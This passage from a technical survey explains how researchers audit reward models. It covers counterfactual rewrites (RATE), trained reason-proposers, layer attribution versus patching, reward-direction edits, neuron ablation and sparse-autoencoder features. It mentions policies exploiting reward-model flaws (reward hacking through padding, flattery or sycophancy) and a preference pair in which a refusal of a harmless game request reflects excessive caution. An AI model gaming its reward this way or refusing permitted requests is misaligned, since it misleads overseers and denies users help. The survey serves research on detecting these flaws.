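where the two versions of each answer differ in nothing but length.

Usually only one version of a text exists, so a language model has to write the other. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how this can go wrong. They took film reviews and added typos to those that began with a vowel. A sensible reward model should ignore the first letter, so the true effect of starting with a vowel is about zero. They then told GPT-4o to make a review start with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

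RATE corrects for this by rewriting the text a second time, back to the original property. When GPT-4o made the review start with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0, because both have the same side effects from GPT-4o's rewriting.

An example with invented scores shows the same thing for length. Suppose the rewriter also tidies the prose whenever it lengthens or shortens an answer.

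| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.0 (short) | 2.5 (long) | 2.2 (short) | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3 |
| Long answer | 3.0 (long) | 3.4 (short) | 3.9 (long) | 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4 | 3.9 − 3.4 = 0.5 |

Comparing the two original answers suggests that length adds 2.0 points. For the short answer, the single-rewrite estimate adds the gain from tidier prose (1.2) to the effect of length. For the long answer, it subtracts that gain (0.9) from the effect of length, so length appears to lower the score. RATE compares two tidied texts in both rows, and its average estimate is 0.4.

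Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the property under study. The first condition is harder to meet when the property is length, because the rewriter has to add content to make an answer longer. If it adds a useful fact and then removes it when shortening the answer, RATE counts the value of the fact as an effect of length. The wording of the instruction also partly defines the property, so RATE measures a different effect with "make this more helpful" than with "make this more helpful by adding relevant information".

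RATE did well in two tests with known answers. In the first, the researchers added typos to an increasing share of the words in the vowel reviews. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the other two estimates moved away from zero. In the second, they used a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length, as the reward model. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, however strongly length and sentiment were correlated in the data.

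On several open reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a plain comparison of averages did, and larger estimates of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. One of these models was designed to correct another's biases, including its length bias. By RATE's estimates, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity. Such checks are affordable, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

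We can't tell from a property's average effect whether it changes which answer wins. *DynaCF* (2026) measures this by rewriting only surface features of the preferred answer, such as its formatting or tone, and recording how much the score gap between the two answers changes and whether it turns negative. For example, a rewrite that lowers the preferred answer's score by 1 reverses the preference if the gap was 0.5, but not if it was 2.

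### Training a model to propose the reasons

To test a property by rewriting answers, someone must first name the property. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate this step in *RewardExplainer*. They train a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt and two answers and suggest reasons why one scored higher, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

The explainer first learns the format from about 4,800 examples with reasons written by GPT-4o. It then proposes reasons for 4,000 new pairs, and another language model tests each reason with two edits. The first adds the property to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward model's score for that answer. The second removes the property from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. A round of DPO then trains the explainer with reasons that passed both tests as the preferred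 examples and an equal number of failed reasons as the rejected ones.

For the evaluation, the researchers took 300 unseen pairs for each of three reward models and generated three reasons per pair. The table gives the share of reasons that passed both tests when the explainer was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Contrastive Explanations is an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of properties.

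| Reward model | Contrastive Explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before DPO | RewardExplainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Learning from the edits clearly helps, and the lead over GPT-4o on RM-Mistral-7B persisted across three training runs with different random seeds. The absolute pass rate is less impressive, since more than half of the final reasons failed at least one of the two tests, even though a score change of any size in the right direction counted as a pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests.

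He and colleagues also gave a language model each reason without the scores and asked which answer the reason fitted better. The model chose the higher-scoring answer 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% when it was given GPT-4o's reasons. This tests whether a reason describes a real difference between the answers and matches it to the right one, but a reason can do that and still have no influence on the score.

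The edits have the weakness that RATE was built to correct, because each edited answer is compared with its original. Requiring success in both directions offers some protection. If every edit also polished the prose, the polish would make the first test easier to pass and the second harder. The protection is weaker when adding a property also adds new content. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring answer was muddled and said cattle have wings. To make it answer directly, the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Some of that rise may have come from stating the truth plainly. The opposite edit was cleaner because it moved the same statement to the end of the better answer instead of adding content. That lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8.

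The researchers then used the explainer to look for biases. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they kept the reasons that passed both tests in cases where the reward model had disagreed with the human label. These reasons fell into six types, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details and adding precise-looking confidence ranges. For each of the three reward models, they added the biases they had found to rejected answers and trained the model further on the result. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from extra training of any kind. The proportions were similar for the other two models.

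### Biases that nobody tests

A reward model gives the same text the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences, so when a score changes by more than that after an edit, the edit caused the change. Attributing the change to one property is harder, because the edit may have changed other properties too.

Each method is also limited in what it can find. A token search covers every answer of one particular length, but no others. RATE measures only the properties that someone thought to list. RewardExplainer can suggest unlisted properties, but only from differences between the two answers it compares, so it misses any bias that neither answer triggers. Audits of models with deliberately planted biases can measure how much a search misses. Some researchers argue that reading high-scoring text may uncover as much as studying a network's internal features does.

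These tests don't show how a network computes its score. The training experiments on Llama and Gemma showed that a reward model's leaning towards "freedom" or "love" depends on its base model, but not whether the leaning comes from the inherited layers, the new reward direction or the interaction between them. Christian and colleagues leave that question to mechanistic methods and have published the checkpoints from their training runs for others to study.

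## Tracing a reward score through the network

To find out how a scalar reward model computes a score, researchers can start by dividing the score among the parts of the network.

### Dividing the score

Each layer of a transformer adds two outputs to the residual stream. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. At the last token, the final activation is therefore

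h_final = h_embed + attn_1 + ff_1 + attn_2 + ff_2 + …

where h_embed is the token's initial representation. The dot product of w_r with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so

r = w_r · h_embed + w_r · attn_1 + w_r · ff_1 + w_r · attn_2 + w_r · ff_2 + …

Each term is one block's contribution to the score. Some reward models also add a constant, which doesn't affect score gaps.

A normalisation step just before the dot product complicates this. Networks of the Llama type divide the final activation by its overall size and multiply each entry by a learned weight. The learned weights are the same for every text, so we can merge them into w_r. The size depends on every block's output, so changing one block's output would also change the other blocks' contributions. The score splits exactly into contributions from each block only if we hold the size fixed at its value for that text.

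In this invented two-layer example, each number is one part's contribution to the score gap between the preferred answer and the other one.

| Part of the network | Contribution to the gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial representation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, attention | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, feed-forward | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, attention | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | 1.8 | 2.5 |

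The gap is 2.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred answer a 92% chance of winning. The middle column attributes the gap to parts of the network, and the last feed-forward block contributes the most. The running total is only 0.2 after layer 1 and passes half the gap, 1.25, in layer 2.

A contribution measures only what a block adds directly to the score, but blocks also affect each other. Suppose 1.5 of the last feed-forward block's 1.8 depends on something the first feed-forward block wrote into the residual stream. If we patch the first block's output so that it no longer differs between the answers, its own −0.2 disappears, the last block's contribution drops to 0.3, and the gap falls from 2.5 to 1.2. Patching therefore gives the first block an effect of 1.3, although its attribution was −0.2. Only the normalisation and the dot product come after the last block, so patching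 it at the last token removes only its 1.8, and the two methods must agree.

### The depth at which the preference appears

In April 2026, the single-author preprint *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduced a software library that computes these quantities for open reward models and reported a first set of experiments. The experiments cover two 8-billion-parameter models with 32 layers each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has one reward direction. ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions as w_r. Each model scored about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

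Nadaf calls the running total a "Reward Lens", after the logit lens, an older method that applies a language model's vocabulary layer to its intermediate activations. For each pair, he recorded the depth at which the gap first reached half its final value. Depth runs from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth, and the average size of the final gap.

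| Category | Skywork, depth | Skywork, gap | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, half the gap typically appears only in the last few layers. Nadaf interprets this as a sign of a single preference mechanism near the output, and ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths as a sign of its multi-score design.

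Both readings go beyond what was measured. Training fits w_r only to the final activation, so an earlier layer could already separate good answers from bad ones along another direction, and the lens would miss it. Training a separate probe at every layer would check this directly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does this for policies, using probes that learn to distinguish the activation difference "chosen minus rejected" from its negative. If such a probe succeeded halfway up a reward model, the late depth found with the lens would show only where the information lines up with w_r.

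The lens also leaves out the normalisation at intermediate layers. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, and this alone makes early gaps look small compared with the final one. Nadaf states that applying the normalisation at every layer hardly affects the depths, but gives no figures for the comparison.

The size of the final gap may explain ArmoRM's depths more simply than the multi-score design does. Depth increases with the gap across all four categories, from correctness, which has the smallest of both, to safety, which has the largest. When the final gap is tiny, a chance difference in a middle layer can easily exceed half of it. Four categories are too few to settle the matter.

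The attributions are more consistent. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category Nadaf tabulated. In Skywork, the two or three blocks before it made the top ten nearly as often, while ArmoRM's other top contributors varied more. Skywork's top-ten lists barely differed between categories. Nadaf takes this similarity as evidence of one shared circuit, but it would also occur if the last blocks wrote the largest numbers into the residual stream for every text.

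### Attribution compared with patching

The paper's main result is negative. Nadaf ranked all 64 blocks of each model by the size of their attribution and again by the effect of patching, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
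| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had by far the largest attribution, 5.60, but a patching effect near zero. The first feed-forward block had an unremarkable attribution but a patching effect of 30.31. Nadaf explains this difference by redundancy, saying that parallel paths make up for a change to a late block, whereas nothing downstream can repair a change to an early one.

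That explanation can't be right for the last block, because no block comes after it to compensate. If patching had replaced the block's output at the last token, the score would have changed by roughly the block's attribution, apart from the rescaling. The paper's appendix suggests another cause for the near-zero effect.

Attribution uses activations at the last token only, while Nadaf's patching copies a block's activations at all positions from the rejected answer's run into the preferred answer's run. The two texts usually differ in length, so the code cuts the copy to the length they share. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. Patching the last feed-forward block then changes only earlier positions, which can no longer influence the score, so the effect is exactly zero whatever the block contributes. If the preferred answer is shorter, its last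 token receives an activation from partway through the rejected answer. The patch copies the last token's activation to the last token only when both texts have the same number of tokens. Nadaf doesn't report the lengths, but a longer preferred answer would explain the near-zero effect for the largest contributor.

The same procedure is drastic at the other end of the network, because the first feed-forward block mostly encodes which word is at each position. Copying its output across the whole shared length in effect replaces much of the text with a different text, while the initial representations still come from the original. The effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs, so the patch did much more than cancel a preference. It probably produced activations that no real text would.

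The sample is also tiny, with three pairs per model, because Nadaf patched only the first pair in each category. He acknowledges that the individual correlations are point estimates. Their p-values are calculated as if the 64 blocks were independent observations, although each block feeds into later ones. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was +0.42 but the rank correlation was +0.125. Nadaf attributes the difference to single extreme blocks. The paper's text reports three negative correlations, but its table shows four. The Python package index (PyPI) page for the *reward-lens* library describes the relationship as "never positive", although two of the six values are positive.

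The two-layer example still shows that a block's direct contribution and its total effect are different quantities. The experiment does not show how much they differ in reward models. It also does not support Nadaf's remark that they differ more in reward models than in generative ones, because he tested no generative model.

### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would use pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that patching is most informative with such pairs, and recommends adding control patches of unrelated activations. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the second input in patching "essentially defines the task". Two ordinary answers from RewardBench differ in almost every word, so patching between them measures the influence of all those differences at once. Patching between two versions of one answer, with the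 same number of tokens and only one word changed, would measure the influence of that word.

Work on generative models also offers better controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 questions to choose which layers to patch, and tested those layers on 512 others. It patched at fixed token positions and in both directions. As controls, it replaced an activation with itself, which should do nothing, and added random changes of equal size. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) patched at the position where the model makes its decision, on 250 prompts.

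The last token is the natural position to patch in a reward model. Patching each block there, over a few hundred matched pairs, would show how well attribution predicts causal effects. Attribution must predict the effect accurately for the last feed-forward block, but its predictions should get worse for earlier blocks because more of the network comes after them.

### Bias probes and concept directions

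The bias tests in the *reward-lens* experiments deserve little weight. For each suspected bias, the library scores a neutral and a biased version of each answer, then divides the average score difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get Cohen's d. Nadaf had three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. With two pairs, d depends mostly on how similar the two differences happen to be. Differences of −1.0 and −1.2 give a d of −7.8, while differences of −1 and −3, which are larger on average, give only −1.4. So the reported values of −5.82 and −11.92 for sycophancy don't show a strong effect. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

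For at least one bias, measurements on full benchmarks point in the opposite direction to Nadaf's two pairs, which suggest that Skywork penalises a confident tone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three from a newer Skywork generation, on questions from four benchmarks. All five scored a wrong answer lower when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Putting the same hedge before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

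Nadaf also looked for directions that represent concepts. For each concept, he subtracted the average activation of texts without it from that of texts with it, then measured the cosine similarity between the result and w_r. In Skywork, agreement had the highest similarity, at 0.34 (1 would mean the same direction). When he added the direction to the activation in increasing amounts, the reward rose linearly, which he takes as a strong sign that the network represents the concept linearly.

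But by default the library adds the direction at the final layer, where only the normalisation and the dot product remain, and a dot product responds linearly to any direction. For all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, so it adds almost no information beyond the cosine. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but oddly their directions both have positive cosines with w_r (0.26 and 0.25). The directions may share something unrelated to the concepts, such as the general quality of the example texts.

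### Editing the reward direction

Nadaf suggests subtracting an unwanted direction from w_r as a future experiment. Two other groups have tested this kind of edit on many more examples.

Fein and colleagues find a bias direction p, of length 1, by averaging the difference between activations for biased and unbiased texts. They then remove it from the final activation before the reward model computes the score:

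h_new = h − (p · h) p

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, leave the activation alone and remove the unwanted component from w_r instead. For a single direction removed completely, the two edits are the same, since

w_r · (h − (p · h) p) = (w_r − (w_r · p) p) · h

*HARVE* introduces a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs. In most of them, a language model had rewritten a good answer to contain one flaw, such as fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. For each of eight reward models, the researchers chose the three or four flaws that it handled worst, estimated one direction per flaw from training pairs on which the model had preferred the flawed answer, and used these directions to edit w_r. On held-out pairs with those flaws, the edit raised Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.9% to 84.4%, while its accuracy on the other flaws fell from 91.2%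 to 89.6%. Finetuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary preference data reached at most 73.6% on the chosen flaws. Across the eight models, the edit improved accuracy on the chosen flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

This is causal evidence about the last step of the computation. The final activation contained the information needed to reject many of the flawed answers, but w_r weighted it badly. Liu and colleagues did more than delete the unwanted component, however. In all eight models they subtracted between 1.1 and 2.5 times the component, which reversed its sign, so the edited models penalise what they used to reward.

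Fein and colleagues found that removing a direction reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position, but worked poorly for sycophancy and for a preference for the style of particular language models. They conclude that no single direction captures those last two biases well. Neither group's edit shows which earlier blocks detect a flaw, because it acts after all of them have run.

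### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (June 2026), Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of open language models. They used three sizes per family, three random seeds, and three training sets: the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, and both together. In each model, they set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data, then measured how often the model still gave the right answer the higher score.

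Removing these neurons from the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Removing them from the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one goal and suppress the other.

General damage to the model from removing the neurons could also explain most of these numbers. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the refusal in almost every pair. It was right 98.7% of the time on one set of requests that it should refuse, and 5.8% of the time on the matching set that it should answer. After the removal, the two figures were 71% and 33%, both closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The scores of preferred and rejected answers also drew closer together. Tanwar and Atanasova found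 that removing randomly chosen neurons had less effect, but random neurons are also less active, so removing them disturbs the network less.

About half of the selected neurons were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with the 30% expected by chance. In the models trained on both goals, removing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while removing the neurons specific to one goal lowered them by about 1 point or less. The researchers also ran a patching experiment, whose results are harder to explain as damage. They copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the model trained on both, and recorded whether the two sources moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons.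 On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, hardly different from the +0.09 for random neurons. This is some evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons in small models, but it comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tests.

This study did not rank neurons by their contribution along w_r, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Nadaf's correlations. The editing experiments don't confirm or contradict them either. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measured how close each answer's activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model was to the typical activation for each of several kinds of preference. Some answers were far from every typical activation, which suggests that the listed preferences don't cover everything the model rewards. This method is also observational and does not identify the blocks involved.

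### Circuit-Aware Reward Training

In the position paper *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Jing Liu (2025) proposes a way to find the circuits behind a reward model's mistakes and try to repair them during training. Liu hypothesizes that reward models develop separate circuits for rare kinds of preference, that these circuits get too little training to be reliable, and that policies learn to exploit them. If so, reward hacking would be mainly a failure on rare inputs.

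The proposed method first finds neurons that are more active on rare inputs than on common ones, groups those that fire together into circuits, and confirms each circuit by patching. It then gives each circuit a vulnerability score, which is higher if the circuit responds inconsistently to similar inputs, if small changes to its activation have a large effect on the reward, or if few rare inputs activate it. Finally, developers would generate extra training examples that activate the vulnerable circuits, penalise erratic activations, and combine several reward models with different weaknesses.

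The paper also states a bound on the error for rare inputs. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the number of specialised circuits and shrinks with the square root of the number of rare training examples, so four times as many examples would halve it. The paper neither proves the bound nor reports an experiment. The evidence for specialised circuits comes from work by the same author and coworkers on rare words in language models. The method's loss would also need changing before anyone could try it on preference data, because it compares each score with a target reward, and preference pairs only show which of two answers was preferred.

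None of the 2026 studies described here tests the hypothesis. Tanwar and Atanasova found heavily shared neurons, which is some evidence against separate circuits, but they compared two training goals rather than rare and common inputs. In *HARVE*, changing w_r alone corrected many failures, which suggests that some failures can be fixed without retraining circuits. A direct test would be to select the supposed rare-input neurons on one half of a dataset, switch them off, and check on the other half whether accuracy falls more for rare pairs than for common ones. The test should also switch off other, equally active neurons for comparison, because of the same problem that weakens the removal experiments above.

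### Reward models that write a judgement

A generative reward model has no w_r, but there is a partial substitute. Suppose the judge answers with a single letter, A or B. Its vocabulary layer has one row for each letter, and the difference between their scores is

(row_A − row_B) · h_final

The difference between the two rows can replace w_r, and the result divides into contributions in the same way. This division explains less, though, because the letter depends both on which answer the judge prefers and on which letter stands for that answer. A block with a large contribution might only look up the letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* addresses this problem in multiple-choice questions with two sets of altered prompts, one that swaps the letters and one that swaps the contents.

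Many judges write an assessment before the verdict, and the final step then reveals even less about how the judge compared the answers. Once the judge has written that answer B contains a factual error, choosing A may take little more than reading that sentence. The computation of interest is spread over the hundreds of tokens before the verdict, each with its own final activation, and no single direction measures quality. Patching is also harder, because changing an early activation can alter the next word, after which the two runs contain different texts and their positions no longer correspond. Researchers can hold the written assessment fixed and patch only the verdict, but that leaves out how the judge arrived at the assessment.

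## Sparse features that raise and lower reward

One feed-forward block can respond to politeness, spelling and web addresses in the same text, so attributing the score to whole blocks gives only a coarse explanation. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can instead divide the score among features and estimate how many points each one adds.

### A feature's share of the score

For the final layer, a short calculation gives the answer. An SAE rewrites the final activation at the last token as

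h_final = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + e

where d_j is the direction of feature j and z_j is its activation, which is zero for most features. The vector b is the same for every text, and e is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Taking the dot product with w_r turns each term into reward points:

r = w_r · b + z_1 (w_r · d_1) + z_2 (w_r · d_2) + … + w_r · e

A feature's share is its activation times the dot product of its direction with w_r. Nadaf's *reward-lens* library includes this calculation. The shares add up exactly only if we hold the normalisation fixed, as with the division among blocks.

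In this invented example, answer A beats answer B by 2.2 points.

| Feature | w_r · d | Activation in A | Activation in B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Apologises | −0.3 | 0 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Ends by offering more help | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Error | | | | +0.5 |

The apology feature adds 0.6 to the gap because B apologises and A doesn't. The three features together account for 1.7 points, and the remaining 0.5 comes from the SAE's error (last row). The error's contribution can be large even when the SAE does well on the usual measures, because SAE training minimises the error over thousands of dimensions and w_r is only one direction in that space. An SAE could capture 90% of the variation in the activations and still miss much of the score gap if the missing 10% lies along w_r.

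At earlier layers this direct share leaves out the feature's influence on later blocks, just as it does for whole blocks. Researchers therefore start with an estimate based on the gradient, which is the change in reward per unit of change in the activation:

effect of removing feature j ≈ −z_j · (d_j · gradient)

Attribution patching estimates every feature's effect on the score from one forward and one backward pass through the network, which give the gradient at every token. It approximates activation patching with less compute, but it assumes that the effect is proportional to the feature's activation, which often isn't true. Suppose the score rises steadily by 1 point as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero, but removing the feature would lower the score by 1 point. Averaging the gradient over several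 activations between 0 and 2 gives a better estimate. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 the gradient is 1, 1, 0 and 0, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying that by the activation of 2 gives the correct estimate of 1 point lost.

We can check feature j's effect on the reward by subtracting its contribution, z_j d_j, from the activation, running the rest of the network and recording the new reward.

### Riggs and Brinkmann's search

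Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann combined these steps in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post. Their reward model was based on GPT-J, an early open language model, and trained on most of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the residual stream at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH-RLHF conversations.

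Riggs scored the HH-RLHF pairs with the reward model, leaving out a few very long ones, and studied the 2,000 with the largest score gaps. This makes strong effects easier to find but misses features that matter only when the two scores are close. Riggs acknowledges that the search must have missed many features.

He then estimated the effect of all 32,000 features in a layer by attribution patching, averaging the gradient over four steps. He took the 300 features with the largest estimates, removed them one at a time, and measured the actual change in reward. This took roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to remove all 32,000. For each feature that passed, he read the texts where removing it changed the reward most, guessed what property it represented, and wrote short test answers with and without that property, many of them to a question about the capital of France.

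One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the rejected answer's score, because the feature wasn't active there. In the test texts, "I don't know" scored −7.19, below both the correct answer and a joke about the user's mother. Removing the feature raised the score of every text that activated it, but these texts still scored below the correct answer. Punctuation may explain some of the remaining gap, because it also raised the score and differed between the texts.

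Several features responded to pieces of web addresses, such as the "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com", and lowered the reward. An answer with an invented address scored worse than an unrelated fact about Paris. Removing the five strongest of these features did not eliminate the difference.

Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward considerably. Riggs found four features involved, including one for the punctuation after "thank you". Removing all four brought the reward back down to that of the plain answer in only two of the altered texts. The reward was also much higher when the assistant said that the user was right and it was wrong, and this also held for questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Removing three features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", reversed only part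 of this increase.

The most systematic test concerned repeated text. Riggs averaged over five questions and four wordings, and removed a repetition feature together with a second one that responded to punctuation after a repeat. Reward rose most for exact repeats, slightly for paraphrased repeats, and not at all for answers without repetition, as it should if the repetition feature detects repetition. Part of the penalty remained here too, even after he removed the next few features on the list.

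If removing features at one layer leaves some of a phrase's effect in place, the rest must pass through other features at that layer or through the SAE's error, because every later layer computes from the residual stream. Riggs leans towards other features and suspects that the SAE had split single concepts into many overlapping ones. Consistent with this, the web-address features had unusually similar directions. But the test texts also differed in more than the property of interest, so some of the unexplained difference may have nothing to do with the phrase.

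Features that responded to film titles and famous names seemed to affect the reward, but Riggs could not write test texts that exploited them. The SAEs on later layers were also less interpretable and reproduced the activations less accurately, which is a drawback for studying reward models because the later layers are closest to the score.

### Would reading the texts have been enough?

A reader of the post objected that a simpler method might have found the same biases. Someone could notice that high-scoring answers often contain thanks, then add thanks to other answers and see whether the score rises. The reader said that developers already work this way and that this is how they found the preference for long answers.

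Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and also help to isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer by hand to test for length bias might delete its final full stop without noticing, and a list of the features that appeared or disappeared would show this. The argument is reasonable, but the post doesn't compare features with the plainer method, a baseline Riggs listed as future work. RewardExplainer later found several biases from texts and scores alone, which gives the objection some support.

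Other readers found the features surprisingly crude. Penalising web addresses in general is a poor rule, since language models know many useful ones. Riggs attributed the crude features to a weak reward model and inconsistent data. On average, the reward model scored the preferred answer only 1.04 higher than the other answer over the whole dataset, and 1.36 higher on the part it had trained on. He expected a reward model like the one used for ChatGPT to behave much better.

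One commenter counted strings in the HH-RLHF training data to see where the rules might have come from. In the pairs where only one answer contained the string, the split was as follows.

| String | Only in the preferred answer | Only in the rejected answer | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model with no other information about the answers would fit the labels best by subtracting the logarithm of the ratio, which is 1.55 points for a web address and 0.33 for "I don't know". Training on the labels therefore leads the model to penalize addresses, whatever the annotators' reasons were. For "I don't know", Riggs measured a change of 1.2 points, well above 0.33, but he picked that text because the effect was large, so the comparison is only suggestive.

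The reward model might get the 199 exceptions wrong, as the commenter pointed out. It might also get them right, either because other features outweigh the penalty or because the address feature stays inactive there and responds to something more specific than its name suggests. Running the SAE on those 199 pairs would distinguish these possibilities.

The commenter also suspected that the test texts were unlike anything in the training data, and that the reward model might score ordinary answers more sensibly. Riggs thought this was likely for the text containing thanks. In the HH-RLHF conversations, the assistant says "My pleasure" after the user thanks it. As far as Riggs knew, though he had not checked, the assistant never says both the thanks and the reply. High scores for such text show how the reward model generalises rather than what it learned about real answers. They can still affect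 training if the policy happens to produce the phrase, though a KL penalty makes that less likely.

### SAFER and the choice of training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to select training pairs, whereas Riggs and Brinkmann had used them to explain scores. They trained reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations three quarters of the way up each model. Each SAE was trained first on 100 million tokens of general text, then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data, where the researchers expected the activations to summarize the sentence.

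For each feature they added up its activations over all the preferred answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme values. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 0 gets only 0.03, even though it appears only in preferred answers. GPT-4o then read the texts that activated the features with the largest positive or negative values, and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. In a sample of 500 features, it gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time. The researchers kept 32 features with the top rating, such as one for refusing to give illegal guidance and one for insults.

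The sign of a feature can be misleading. One feature counted as unsafe because it was more active in rejected answers, but according to the human description, it responded to text about avoiding violence and showing respect. In one of its example pairs, the preferred answer gives tips for a move in a video game, and the rejected answer refuses because the move isn't "safe or positive". Here the feature seems to pick up excessive caution, which neither "safe" nor "unsafe" describes well.

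Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to score how strongly each pair favored safety, based on how much more safe-feature activity and less unsafe-feature activity the preferred answer had per token than the other answer. They then retrained the reward models after altering the labels of some of the highest-scoring pairs or removing some of the lowest-scoring ones. As controls, they selected pairs at random or by the gap between the original reward model's scores for the two answers. The table gives percent accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench for the largest alteration they tried and the removal rate that worked best.

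| Selection of pairs | 1B, 5% altered (safety / chat) | 1B, 4% removed | 3B, 5% altered | 3B, 4% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 92.3 / 89.4 | 92.3 / 89.4 | 94.9 / 89.1 | 94.9 / 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 / 84.1 | 93.0 / 91.1 | 93.9 / 84.6 | 94.3 / 92.7 |
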